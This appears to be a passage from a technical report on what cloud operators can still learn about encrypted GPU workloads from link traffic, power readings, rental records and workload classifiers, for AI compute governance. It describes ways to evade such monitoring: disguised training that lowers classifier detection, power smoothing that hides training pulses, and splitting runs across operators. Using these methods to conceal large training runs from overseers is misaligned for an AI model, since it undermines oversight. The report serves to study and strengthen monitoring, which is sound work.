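The amount of data transferred depends heavily on settings. On another Blackwell card, vLLM's default policy moved 2.3 GiB of cache out of the GPU. Yin and Wang then set it to save only data that had already appeared at least twice, which cut the total to 2.3 MB. An operator would have seen traffic fall about a thousandfold even though the customer was still doing the same kind of work.

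A service can also load models repeatedly. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues studied a system that switched among three models on one H100, serving one at a time. Requests could wait up to 80 seconds, so the software collected and processed a batch for one model before loading the next. The operator would see a transfer of 16 to 27 GB at every change of model.

### How training differs, and where it overlaps

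Training needs a steady supply of new data, and the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can resume after a failure. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint of the weights alone would send 140 GB out of the GPUs, and one with everything needed to resume could be several times larger. An operator might therefore expect a small, continuous flow of data into the GPUs and occasional large bursts out.

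Training on text can require surprisingly little input data. It takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 420 billion operations per token for this model. If each GPU in a server of eight H100s sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the server processes about 7,600 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is only 30 KB per second, close to the 19 KB per second of results in the inference example. Training on images or video would usually need much more input.

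Timing could help an operator tell training from inference. A large training step often takes seconds, while the service in Yin and Wang's test exchanged data with the GPU about 37 times per second. The direction of the transfers helps too, since a text-generating service keeps sending results out and a training run mostly takes data in.

Most communication in training is between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of just over 40 billion parameters on eight B200s and found that confidential mode slowed the work by 10% to 13%. They attribute the whole slowdown to encryption on NVLink. The encryption reduced the speed of large transfers between GPUs by 10% to 18%, and small writes took about four times as long. None of that traffic crosses the link to the processor, so that link can be almost idle during a busy training run on one server.

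A training run on several servers may look very different if the servers have to exchange their model updates through the CVM, as NVIDIA's August 2025 release required. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the updates come to 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The customer can compress them or exchange them less often, but the operator would probably still see very large transfers in both directions at regular intervals. Few single-server inference services would produce this pattern.

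Several other patterns are ambiguous:

- **A large initial load.** Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, starts with the same load as inference. A model trained from scratch may need no load at all, because the GPU can generate the random starting weights itself.
- **Large transfers out of the GPU.** These could be checkpoints or cached conversations. Checkpoints usually go on to storage soon afterwards, so the operator could compare the link with its disk records.
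- **A mixture of both.** In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from them, so one job alternates between inference and training.

An operator watching the link can therefore most easily recognise a few distinctive events, such as a model load or a large exchange between servers. The link is least informative for small jobs on a single server, where light traffic could come from either kind of work.

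### Does link encryption hide more?

All these measurements involve bounce buffers. Direct access would replace them with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) on the PCIe link. Many of Intel's Xeon 6 processors now have hardware support for this, according to *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, a post by Intel employee AnandP.

PCIe sends data in packets, each with a header that gives the request type, destination and length. IDE encrypts the data but normally leaves the header readable, and it adds a code that lets the receiver detect changes. *Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems* (Manocha, 2025) describes two ways to use IDE. One encrypts all traffic between two directly connected ports. The other encrypts selected packets and lets them pass through switches, which must be able to read each packet's destination.

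Version 6.0 of the PCIe standard added an option to encrypt part of the header. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Partial Header Encryption In Integrity And Data Encryption For PCIe*, this is meant to stop attackers from extracting information from headers. The option encrypts some of the memory address and the fields that mark which bytes at the start and end of a request are in use. The weakest setting hides the position within a 256 KB block of memory but shows which block. The strongest hides the position within a 4 TB region, which is more memory than most servers have.

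None of the settings hides the size or timing of the packets. If each packet carried 256 bytes, loading the 140 GB model would take about 550 million packets, so an observer could get a good estimate of the model's size by counting them.

Operators may not be able to use partial header encryption. Intel (2023) states in its guide for device makers that processors with its version of direct access do not support the feature, and that devices must not turn it on. Later Intel processors may support it.

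With direct access, an operator watching from software on the host would see much less than with bounce buffers, because it could no longer count the ciphertext in shared memory. The operator might still have traffic totals from the hardware, and could probably see some of the GPU's interrupts, the signals a device uses to get the processor's attention. Intel's guide says that its processors do not support protected interrupts from these devices.

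An operator with a bus analyser on the link might see slightly more with direct access than with bounce buffers. The addresses in bounce-buffer packet headers point to the shared buffers and reveal little about the customer's program. With direct access, they point to the CVM's own memory, so if the headers are readable, an observer could notice, for example, that the GPU keeps returning to the same region for new input. A marker in front of each packet, probably also readable, shows whether the packet came from a protected environment.

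IDE has had security flaws, including three in its specification that, according to CERT/CC, could make a receiver accept outdated or incorrect data.

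## What do power, scale and running time reveal?

An operator can use the rental record alone to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. Power readings show when the GPUs were busy. On a large job, they can also show thousands of GPUs working in sync, which suggests training, though neither source reveals what the customer computed.

### A ceiling from the rental record

A job cannot do more arithmetic than its hardware allows:

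maximum operations = number of GPUs × seconds rented × peak operations per second

The true figure is lower because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for one another. The operator estimates it by multiplying the ceiling by the job's utilisation, here meaning the average share of peak speed that the job reaches. In NVIDIA's status tool, utilisation instead means the share of time that a GPU is doing any work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that operators already hold most of the data they need for such estimates.

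*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives 10^26 operations as the reporting threshold for training runs in a US executive order that the government rescinded in January 2025. A run of that size lasting 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 10^15. At full speed the run would therefore take about 12,900 GPUs. At an assumed but plausible 40% utilisation, it would take about 32,000.

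An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, which halves both numbers.

| Arithmetic | Peak speed of an H100 | GPUs needed at full speed | GPUs needed at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 10^15 per second | 12,900 | 32,000 |
| 8-bit | About 2 × 10^15 per second | 6,400 | 16,000 |

The operator cannot see which numerical precision the customer uses, and this can affect its estimate of how much computation the customer did. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days could do at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic but 1.6 × 10^26 in 8-bit. A cautious operator would have to assume the 8-bit figure.

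In practice, 8-bit training speeds up less than the peak speeds suggest. In tests on consumer GPUs, *LLMQ* (2025) found that 8-bit training ran about 50% faster than 16-bit training for large enough models. Some of the work stayed in 16-bit, and converting between formats took time. If the speedup were the same on H100s, the likely number of GPUs in the example would fall from 32,000 to about 21,000.

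The ceiling is most useful for ruling out jobs too large for the rented hardware and time. Nobody can do 10^26 operations in 90 days on 5,000 H100s, even in 8-bit arithmetic. A large rental is much weaker evidence that the customer ran one large job, since they may have left many of the GPUs idle or used them for hundreds of small jobs.

### Why power follows computation, but only loosely

Switching transistors and moving data both use electricity, so a GPU draws more power when it computes. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.5 watts for an idle H100 and 696 watts under a stress test.

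This lets the operator lower its upper estimate of how much computation the customer did. If the customer's GPUs sat near idle for half the rental, they did at most half the computation that the rental record alone would allow.

Converting energy into a number of operations is much harder. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports two training runs of the same image classifier on the same server, with the same number of passes through the data. Training used 123 kWh with 512 images per batch and 30 kWh with 4,096. The two runs did roughly the same arithmetic, but an operator judging by energy would have thought the first was about four times as large.

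Power doesn't reveal the precision either. In a test on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, *EnergAIzer* (2026) found that switching a language model from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic made it four to five times faster but raised power only from 150 watts to 160–170. A GPU can also draw close to its maximum power while running well below its peak speed. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports an 8-bit test in which an H100 drew 690 of its 700 watts at 44% of its peak speed.

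Once a GPU is near that limit, extra work mostly makes the job take longer. Wang and colleagues found this in both fine-tuning and inference as they increased the size of the model, the batch or the prompt.

### Training pulses and daily cycles

Large training runs have a rhythm because their GPUs work in lockstep. In each step, every GPU processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then combine their results, and none can start the next step until this exchange is complete.

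*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall close to idle during the exchange. In a large run on H100 servers, the energy of these swings was mainly at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, which correspond to cycles lasting from five seconds down to a third of a second.

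The power swings add up because all the GPUs raise and lower their power draw together. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers and found that the swings grew in proportion to the number of servers. Independent swings would have partly cancelled out, growing about threefold from 2 servers to 16 instead of eightfold.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that the power draw of 100,000 H100s would swing by 66.7 MW, assuming that each GPU falls from 700 watts to about 100. Real swings may be smaller, since developers try to overlap the data exchange with computation.

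Such a rhythm can be visible from outside the site. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that showed power swings at about 0.4 cycles per second, or one every 2.5 seconds. The swings came from data centre workloads, though engineers first took them for a fault in the grid's stability.

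Checkpoints produce a second, slower pattern in power draw. In the fine-tuning runs that Wang and colleagues measured, computation largely stopped while the software saved the model, and power dropped to a plateau. An operator that saw regular drops like this, each followed by a large write to storage, would have good reason to suspect training.

When inference runs across many servers, total power instead depends mainly on how many people are using the service. Each request begins with a short burst of high power while the GPU processes the prompt, followed by a longer period of lower power while it generates the answer, and these bursts overlap across servers. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1 MW inference site using request patterns from Microsoft's cloud. Power rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends.

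A daily cycle is weak evidence of inference, however. In the same study, a simulated site running many separate training and fine-tuning jobs also drew more power during the day, because people submitted jobs then. When an average of 80% of servers were in use, both sites often ran at capacity and the cycle faded.

Inference can also make power rise and fall at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues saw this when they kept a fixed number of requests running at once, because the requests tended to start and finish together. Real users send requests less regularly. With bursty traffic, GPUs sometimes fell to idle between requests, which over a short period might look like a pause in training.

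The contrast between training and inference is clearer across a whole cluster. *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this at Microsoft, aimed to fit more servers into the same power supply. According to Vercellino and colleagues, it found that training clusters, where servers peaked together, had only about 3% of their power capacity to spare, while inference clusters had about 21%.

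### What the measurements look like

Latif and colleagues measured a server with eight H100s. Vercellino and colleagues used servers with four H100s each and counted only the power of the GPUs and main processors, so the kilowatt figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

| Hardware | Work | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, rated at 10.2 kW | Idle | 1.86 kW |
| 8 H100s | Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW |
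| 8 H100s | Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW |
| 8 H100s | Fine-tuning a model based on Llama 2 13B | 7.92 kW |
| 8 H100s | GPU stress test | 7.97 kW |
| 4 H100s, rated at 3.52 kW | Serving Llama 3 70B, 25 requests per second | About 2.8 kW |
| 64 H100s in 16 servers | Training an image generator | About 12 to 48 kW |

The figures from Latif and colleagues are medians of readings taken once a minute.

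Operators can learn little about the type of work from average power. Fine-tuning a language model drew 78% of the server's rated power in tests by Latif and colleagues, and a busy inference service drew about 80% in tests by Vercellino and colleagues. A stress test that produced nothing useful was almost indistinguishable from the fine-tuning run.

The pattern over time is more informative, but it varies between training jobs. The image generator in the last row had much larger swings than the language model runs on the same hardware. Its swings came mostly from pauses in which the software generated images to check the model's progress.

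### What each meter can see

A meter has to take more than two readings per cycle to track a repeating power swing. If the swing repeats every 2.5 seconds, the readings must be less than 1.25 seconds apart. Slower readings will still go up and down, but they won't show the true length of the cycle. Readings taken once a minute are useful only for measuring typical power and spotting long idle periods.

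*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the metering at a Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs and 150 MW of power. The table combines this account with those of other researchers.

| Level | Example | Typical rate | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Sensor on the GPU | 10 readings per second | Training steps, checkpoints and idle time on each GPU |
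| Server | Metered outlets in the Latif study | 1 per minute | Typical load and long idle periods |
| Rack | Meta's power supplies | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | Starts, stops and slow cycles |
| Several racks or part of a building | Meta's power panels and switchboards | 1 per second | Combined load, and pulses slower than about two seconds |
| Grid connection | Utility's recorder | 30 or 60 per second | Pulses from a job that dominates the site |

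The best power readings come from the GPU itself, but it is unclear whether the operator can still get them in confidential mode, let alone ten times a second. Wang and colleagues also warn that the power sensors on the A100 and H100 sample only part of the time and can miss short spikes.

A utility outside the site may see a training run's power pulses more clearly than the operator can in its routine rack logs. Meta built its rack metering to avoid overloading circuits, which trip after seconds or minutes. Ardestani and colleagues considered using the site's power readings to trigger a smoothing system but found them too slow. They attached an oscilloscope to a rack to check the accuracy of its power supply's readings, but considered this too intrusive for the whole fleet. An operator interested in a particular customer could attach oscilloscopes to a few racks.

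Meters higher up in the power distribution system also combine the power use of more customers. A panel at the Meta site can supply up to 197.5 kW, enough for about four racks of 36 GPUs each, while a whole building uses around 30 MW. In a building that size, a customer with one eight-GPU server accounts for less than 0.03% of the power. A customer with 20,000 GPUs may account for most of it, in which case the building's meter mostly measures that customer's power use.

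### Does smoothing for the grid hide the pulse?

Operators increasingly have to smooth these power swings, which can resonate with power lines and generators and damage them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a US utility, limits each site's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. A large training run could easily exceed that limit without smoothing.

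How much of the signal survives depends on where the smoothing takes place. One method stores energy in the rack, charging when the GPUs pause and discharging when they resume. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that spreads a change lasting milliseconds over thirty seconds or more, as seen from the grid. NVIDIA's version is smaller, with 65 joules of storage per GPU, according to eeNews Europe. That would cover a 600-watt drop for only about a tenth of a second, so it has to be combined with other methods.

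Storage hides the pulse from the utility and from any meter between the storage and the grid. That probably includes meters like Meta's, which measure the power entering a rack's power supplies. A sensor on the GPU can still detect the pulse because the GPU's own power still rises and falls.

A second method keeps the GPUs busy. Ardestani and colleagues wrote a small program that performs pointless calculations whenever the real job pauses. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. It slowed the real job by less than 3% and removed the visible power pulses from a training cluster that spanned several buildings. Microsoft built a similar program, and so did Oracle, which describes its version in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*.

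This method weakens the signal at every level, including at the GPU's own sensor. It also makes a waiting GPU look busy, so the operator can no longer use low power to lower its estimate of the computation done. But the program has to run on the customer's GPU, so the method needs the customer's cooperation, as Choukse and colleagues point out.

Newer GPUs can smooth their power draw without extra software. On GB200 GPUs, the customer or the operator can set a minimum power level and limit how quickly power rises and falls. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their measured training run, which increased its energy use by 10.5%. Short peaks can still reach 110% of rated power, so a fast enough meter could still detect some variation. Nobody seems to have published a test of this feature in confidential mode, which GB200 systems may not support.

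Operators might not leave the feature on permanently, because it wears out. Oracle estimates that it lasts one to two years, depending on use, and calls it impractical in the long term. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but say that real use will give a clearer picture.

Smoothing power draw for the grid therefore weakens the best power-based evidence of training, and it will probably become more common as clusters grow. But it cannot hide how large the job is or how long it runs. It may also be a clue, since an operator that has to arrange smoothing with a customer learns that the customer expects large, synchronised swings in power.

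### What stays hidden

Operators cannot identify a model from power, scale and running time. A larger model may run for longer at the same power, and a customer could use the same rental to train one large model or several small ones. Operators also cannot learn anything useful about the data from these signals, because a training step on medical records involves much the same arithmetic as one on novels. Heim and colleagues conclude that operators currently cannot verify what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

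Power, scale and running time also don't reveal a workload's purpose. A pharmaceutical company and a chatbot developer could rent the same number of GPUs for the same period and produce similar power traces. The operator might guess the purpose from the customer's name, but the name comes from the account, not the hardware.

Operators also struggle to tell whether several rentals form one job. Within its own data centres, an operator might notice that the power draw of two accounts' GPUs rises and falls together, or that their servers exchange a lot of data. Smoothing the power draw would remove the first clue, as would training methods in which distant groups of GPUs work independently for long periods.

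When a large training run is split across operators, each may have no clue to its full size. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, seven such sites with H100s could together complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. Each operator would see a rental too small to reach that total in the same period, even in 8-bit arithmetic at full speed.

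## How much workload classification survives encryption?

An operator can probably still recognise a large training run on encrypted GPUs, but nobody has published an accuracy figure for this. The 98.2% accuracy that researchers reported in 2026 relied on nine readings from the GPU's driver, and confidential computing leaves the operator with roughly four of them. Other researchers reached 97% by measuring only a GPU's electric current. They used laboratory equipment on a single GPU and did not test confidential mode.

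Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud operators classify their customers' workloads so that governments could find out who was training the most powerful models. They expected such training to be recognisable by its use of tens of thousands of GPUs, fairly constant rate of arithmetic, regular patterns of traffic between servers, and little traffic to or from the internet. In six interviews, commercial operators said they often already collected such measurements to optimise their services.

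An operator might want to know whether a job is AI, whether it is training or inference, how large it is, and what it is for. Most research is on distinguishing training from inference.

### A classifier with nine signals

Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier on NVML, the NVIDIA library that reports the state of a GPU. They recorded nine signals once a second: how busy the computing units and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the computing units and the memory, and PCIe traffic in each direction.

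The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to make the work look like something else.

Their software cut the recordings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features of each, such as the average power or how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest then classified each window by a vote among 400 decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data.

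On held-out runs, the classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows as training or not training. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well as longer ones.

The classifier also worked on GPU models left out of its training. When it was trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, with each model left out in turn, it was 100% accurate on every model except the B200, where it was at least 99.4% accurate. It had probably seen many of the same programs running on the other GPUs, so this is stronger evidence that it works on new hardware than that it works on new customers. In a separate test on kinds of work it had not seen, none of them disguised, it averaged 97.6%. Classifiers trained on only one GPU model did much worse, and those trained on a consumer card were often below 50% on data centre GPUs.

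Disguised training was harder to detect. After learning from other disguises, the classifier detected an average of 92.2% of training under a new disguise. In the hardest cases, where the disguise's designers had studied the classifier, it detected 43–87%. Once it had learned from examples of a particular disguise, it detected all training under that disguise.

Rahman and Tajdari used no more than eight GPUs in any run and did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, which are common in data centres. Heim and colleagues had already warned that researchers who run the workloads themselves tend to use more uniform software and data than real customers do, so their accuracy figures may overstate how well classification works on commercial workloads.

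### Which of the nine signals are left?

Rahman and Tajdari considered cloud operators a possible user and assumed that they would receive true NVML readings. Under pass-through, the operator receives no NVML readings unless the customer sends them, so it has to use its own measurements instead.

The table gives the likely status of each of the nine signals on a server that uses bounce buffers. Every entry is inferred from how pass-through, the BMC and the encrypted link work, because nobody seems to have tested these signals in confidential mode.

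| Signal in the study | Can the operator still get it? | Where from |
|---|---|---|
| How busy the computing units are | No | |
| How busy the memory is | No | |
| Memory in use | No, apart from rough estimates | Sizes of encrypted transfers |
| Power draw | Probably for each GPU, certainly for the server | BMC, outside meters |
| Temperature | Probably | BMC |
| Clock speed of the computing units | Probably not | |
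| Clock speed of the memory | Probably not | |
| PCIe traffic into the GPU | Approximately | Ciphertext in bounce buffers |
| PCIe traffic out of the GPU | Approximately | Ciphertext in bounce buffers |

Of the study's 166 features, 132 each describe a single signal, and only 57 of those use power, temperature or PCIe traffic. The other 75 are lost. Many of the remaining 34 features are also lost because they combine several signals or track how memory use grows.

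The loss probably affects the classifier's two stages differently. The first stage identifies AI jobs and relies heavily on how much memory the job occupies, how busy the GPU is and how much power it draws. Of these, the operator keeps only the power reading. The second stage separates training from inference using patterns over time rather than absolute levels. The operator can still look for those patterns in the power draw and the link traffic.

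Patterns over time seem to matter more than levels for classifying workloads. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100 and measured the ratio of arithmetic to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. A snapshot of the GPU would not have distinguished these jobs from training, even with full access to the driver.

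The 98.2% figure therefore cannot be carried over to confidential computing. The paper does not report how accurate the classifier is without the missing signals. Deleting those columns from the recordings and retraining the classifier would be a fairly easy way to measure this, but it would not capture the effects of confidential mode itself, which slows PCIe transfers and can change how serving software schedules them.

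There is some evidence that an outside meter can replace the GPU's own power reading. On a desktop computer with one GPU, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML readings with those from a consumer smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each one-watt rise in the NVML reading, with a typical error of 38 watts. Substituting an outside meter would be much harder on a server that several customers share.

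### What can power show by itself?

The best result from an electrical signal alone comes from Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around an H200's power cable and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on language models it had not seen. Always guessing the most common class would have scored about 55%.

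Training stood out mainly because the GPU updates the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have. During the update, the GPU reads and rewrites a large amount of memory, and its computing units spend much of the time waiting. As a result, the current falls briefly and its pattern changes.

Confidential computing should not hide this signal, because the probe needs no driver, but someone should repeat the recordings with confidential mode on.

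The equipment is a bigger problem for operators. The probe took about ten million readings per second. Accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers reduced this to 38,000 per second, the lowest rate they tried. But a GPU's built-in sensor typically provides only about ten readings per second. The H200 in the experiment was also a separate card with its own power cable. The GPUs in eight-GPU servers usually sit on a shared board, so the operator has no obvious place to clamp a probe for each GPU.

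The inference recordings also covered only prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt, and not decode, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill resembles training because both process many tokens at once, so in one respect this made the test harder. But a classifier trained without decode might mislabel a large part of a real chatbot service's work.

### Do these classifiers work on other people's jobs?

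In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings. The GPU was the same type, but the language model was much smaller, at 168 million parameters, and the recording equipment was somewhat different.

Both classifiers performed poorly. One labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the training runs that Kimpson had hidden among inference. An operator could not have known from either classifier which of these errors to expect.

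A commercial cloud operator would face the same difficulty, because it cannot collect labelled examples of every program its customers might run. In confidential mode, it cannot label customers' own jobs either. It would have to run a wide variety of known workloads on its own GPUs and hope that customers' jobs looked similar.

Kimpson tested a different approach that needs no examples of training workloads. The customer first declares what it will run, and the monitor records the GPU's current during that work. Software learns what the declared work looks like and flags any time window that looks different. To reduce false alarms, the monitor raises an alarm only when it has flagged three of the last five windows.

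In laboratory tests, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a test lasting most of a day, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the GPU was idle for nearly all of those hours. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, so the false-alarm rate for a busy service could be as high as six per hour.

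The method tests whether the GPU is doing what the customer declared, which is narrower than testing whether it is training. The monitor's alarm was on almost all the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs. The monitor needs recordings from several days. When Kimpson used a few minutes from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

This approach might suit a customer that runs one steady inference service for months, but a university that lets hundreds of researchers run whatever they like would have far too many workloads to declare. Kimpson also found that the monitor could miss training without any warning if the original recordings included some. Someone therefore has to confirm what the GPU was doing when the recordings were made, and confidential computing prevents the operator from checking.

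### Does the extra energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari argue on physical grounds that training should always be detectable. To train on a token, a model first does a forward pass, processing the token as it would in inference. It then does a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. They conclude that it also takes three times as much energy, and that no disguise can remove the difference.

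The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is per token, and the operator does not know how many tokens the customer processed. Suppose that a server with eight H100s sustains 3.2 quadrillion operations per second. It could be doing any of the following:

| Work | Operations per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 70 billion parameters | 420 billion | 7,600 |
| Prefill with the same model | 140 billion | 22,900 |
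| Prefill with a model three times as large | 420 billion | 7,600 |

All three jobs do the same amount of arithmetic per second and could draw similar power. An operator that measured only energy would have no basis for telling them apart. In the last row, even the token count would help only if the operator also knew the model's size.

An operator could try to estimate the model's size roughly from the initial load over PCIe, and later transfers might show how many tokens go in and out. But the errors are larger than the threefold difference the operator is looking for. Not knowing the numerical precision can throw off the size estimate by a factor of four, and a change of batch size can change the energy used by the same factor.

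Energy use also doesn't reliably indicate how much arithmetic a GPU does during decode, because the GPU spends much of that time waiting for memory. A service that generates text for only a few users at a time may use more energy per token than training does, because the GPU has to read the weights from memory at each decoding step, whether it is serving one user or a hundred.

The threefold difference is real but not very useful to an operator who has only a power meter. The argument would be much stronger if the customer disclosed the model and the number of tokens, and the operator could check those figures. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which Kimpson cites, reports a related result: power draw puts a much tighter limit on hidden computation once a verifier can rerun the declared work.

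### How often would a flag be right?

If training jobs are rare, even a classifier that is 98.2% accurate could be wrong about most of the jobs it flags as training, because a small error rate across many non-training jobs can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose that an operator has 10,000 jobs and that the error rates from Rahman and Tajdari apply to each job. If 5% of the jobs (500) are training, the classifier catches about 495 of them. It also wrongly flags about 291 (3.06%) of the other 9,500. The operator then has 786 flags, of which 63% are correct.

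| Share of jobs that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 5% | 495 | 291 | 63% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |

In the study, 97.4% of the flags were right, but training made up 62% of the recorded runs. A cloud where most customers run inference would be closer to the lower rows of the table. Losing five of the nine signals would probably make the flags less reliable. If the loss doubled the false-positive rate and changed nothing else, only 46% of the flags would be right when training made up 5% of runs.

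The example treats the published rates as rates per job, although the study measured them per window. A day-long job contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, and at 3.06% the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them. If those errors were scattered at random, the operator could remove nearly all of them by waiting for a long run of flags. But some inference jobs may look like training all day, and waiting would not help with those. The study does not report how the errors were distributed among jobs, so the error rate for whole jobs could be much lower or somewhat higher than the table assumes.

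Waiting for several flags before raising an alarm still leaves too many false alarms at the scale of a data centre. Kimpson's monitor waited for several flags and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have about 27,000 false alarms a day.

Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if the operator had to report suspected training to a regulator. They suggested following up uncertain cases, asking customers to declare what they were running, and ignoring the great majority of jobs, which are too small to matter.

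That last suggestion may help more than a better sensor would. The operator still knows how many GPUs each customer rents. If it looks only at customers renting, say, 10,000 GPUs or more, perhaps half will be training large models. The same classifier would then be right 97% of the time, and the operator would have few enough cases to ask each customer directly.

### Can an operator measure from inside the GPU?

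Two other methods collect data inside the GPU and could give an operator information that a power meter cannot. Confidential computing rules out one of them, and the other needs the customer's help.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the GPU's performance counters to check the size of a model during inference. How much arithmetic a language model does and how much data it moves depend on its dimensions, such as the number of layers. When a cloud service claims to be running a model of at least a certain size, the software looks for a smaller model that would have produced the same counts, and rejects the claim if it finds one. The project's code page (sept-usc, *Wave*) describes tests on an H100 and two consumer cards in which the claimed size was 25% above or below the true size.

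According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. They also report that reading the counters increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-second job would take 13 to 54 seconds. Continuous monitoring would be impractical on any rented GPU.

This is impossible in confidential mode, because NVIDIA disables the counters for both the customer and the operator. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists the disabling of counters and other debugging features as a general property of trusted execution environments, the protected areas in which confidential programs run.

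*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted to report its own activity. It proposes sending the GPU a puzzle and measuring how long the answer takes. The answer comes late if another program is using the same parts of the chip.

They designed four kinds of puzzle. One requires a lot of parallel computation, and another requires a long chain of steps that the GPU must do in order. A third uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Running a language model alongside a puzzle delayed the answer, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

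The fourth puzzle tests memory by filling 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and sending queries at unpredictable times. The GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still there. When the data was in the server's main memory instead, the answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer. A model with 72 billion parameters needed so much space that it pushed out some of the data, which made the model detectable.

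All four methods require running code on the GPU. Under pass-through, the operator cannot start that code, so the customer would have to run it inside the CVM and pass on the answers. The customer would also have to accept the overhead, since the three computing puzzles noticeably slowed the language models and the memory test takes up most of the memory on an 80 GB GPU.

A customer that agreed to all this would show that its GPU was busy or its memory was full, not that it was training. The researchers ran the puzzles alongside inference and did not compare inference with training. They also give no false-positive or false-negative rates, so these methods can't yet be compared with the classifiers.

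The puzzles may be more useful for showing that a GPU is idle. A customer that claimed not to be using its GPUs could support the claim by solving puzzles that left the GPUs little capacity for other work. In confidential mode, someone would first have to remeasure the normal response times, because data crosses PCIe differently.

### Size and purpose

Operators can judge the size of an encrypted workload better than its type, because rental records still put an upper limit on the customer's total computation. But operators can't tell from those records whether the customer ran one large job or many small ones.

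Network traffic can help operators work out which GPUs belong to the same job. *LLMPrism* (2025) is a tool for operators whose customers train language models on rented GPUs and do not tell them which GPUs work together. It relies on GPUs in the same training job exchanging data with one another and not with GPUs in other jobs. The software looks at about one minute of network traffic, groups any two GPUs that communicate, and merges overlapping groups, so that each final group is one job.

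The operator could at least group servers by job and calculate an upper limit on each job's computing, because grouping needs only network addresses, which usually stay readable in confidential mode. But grouping does not show what kind of job the servers are running. LLMPrism was applied to customers already known to be training models, and a large inference service can also spread one model across several servers.

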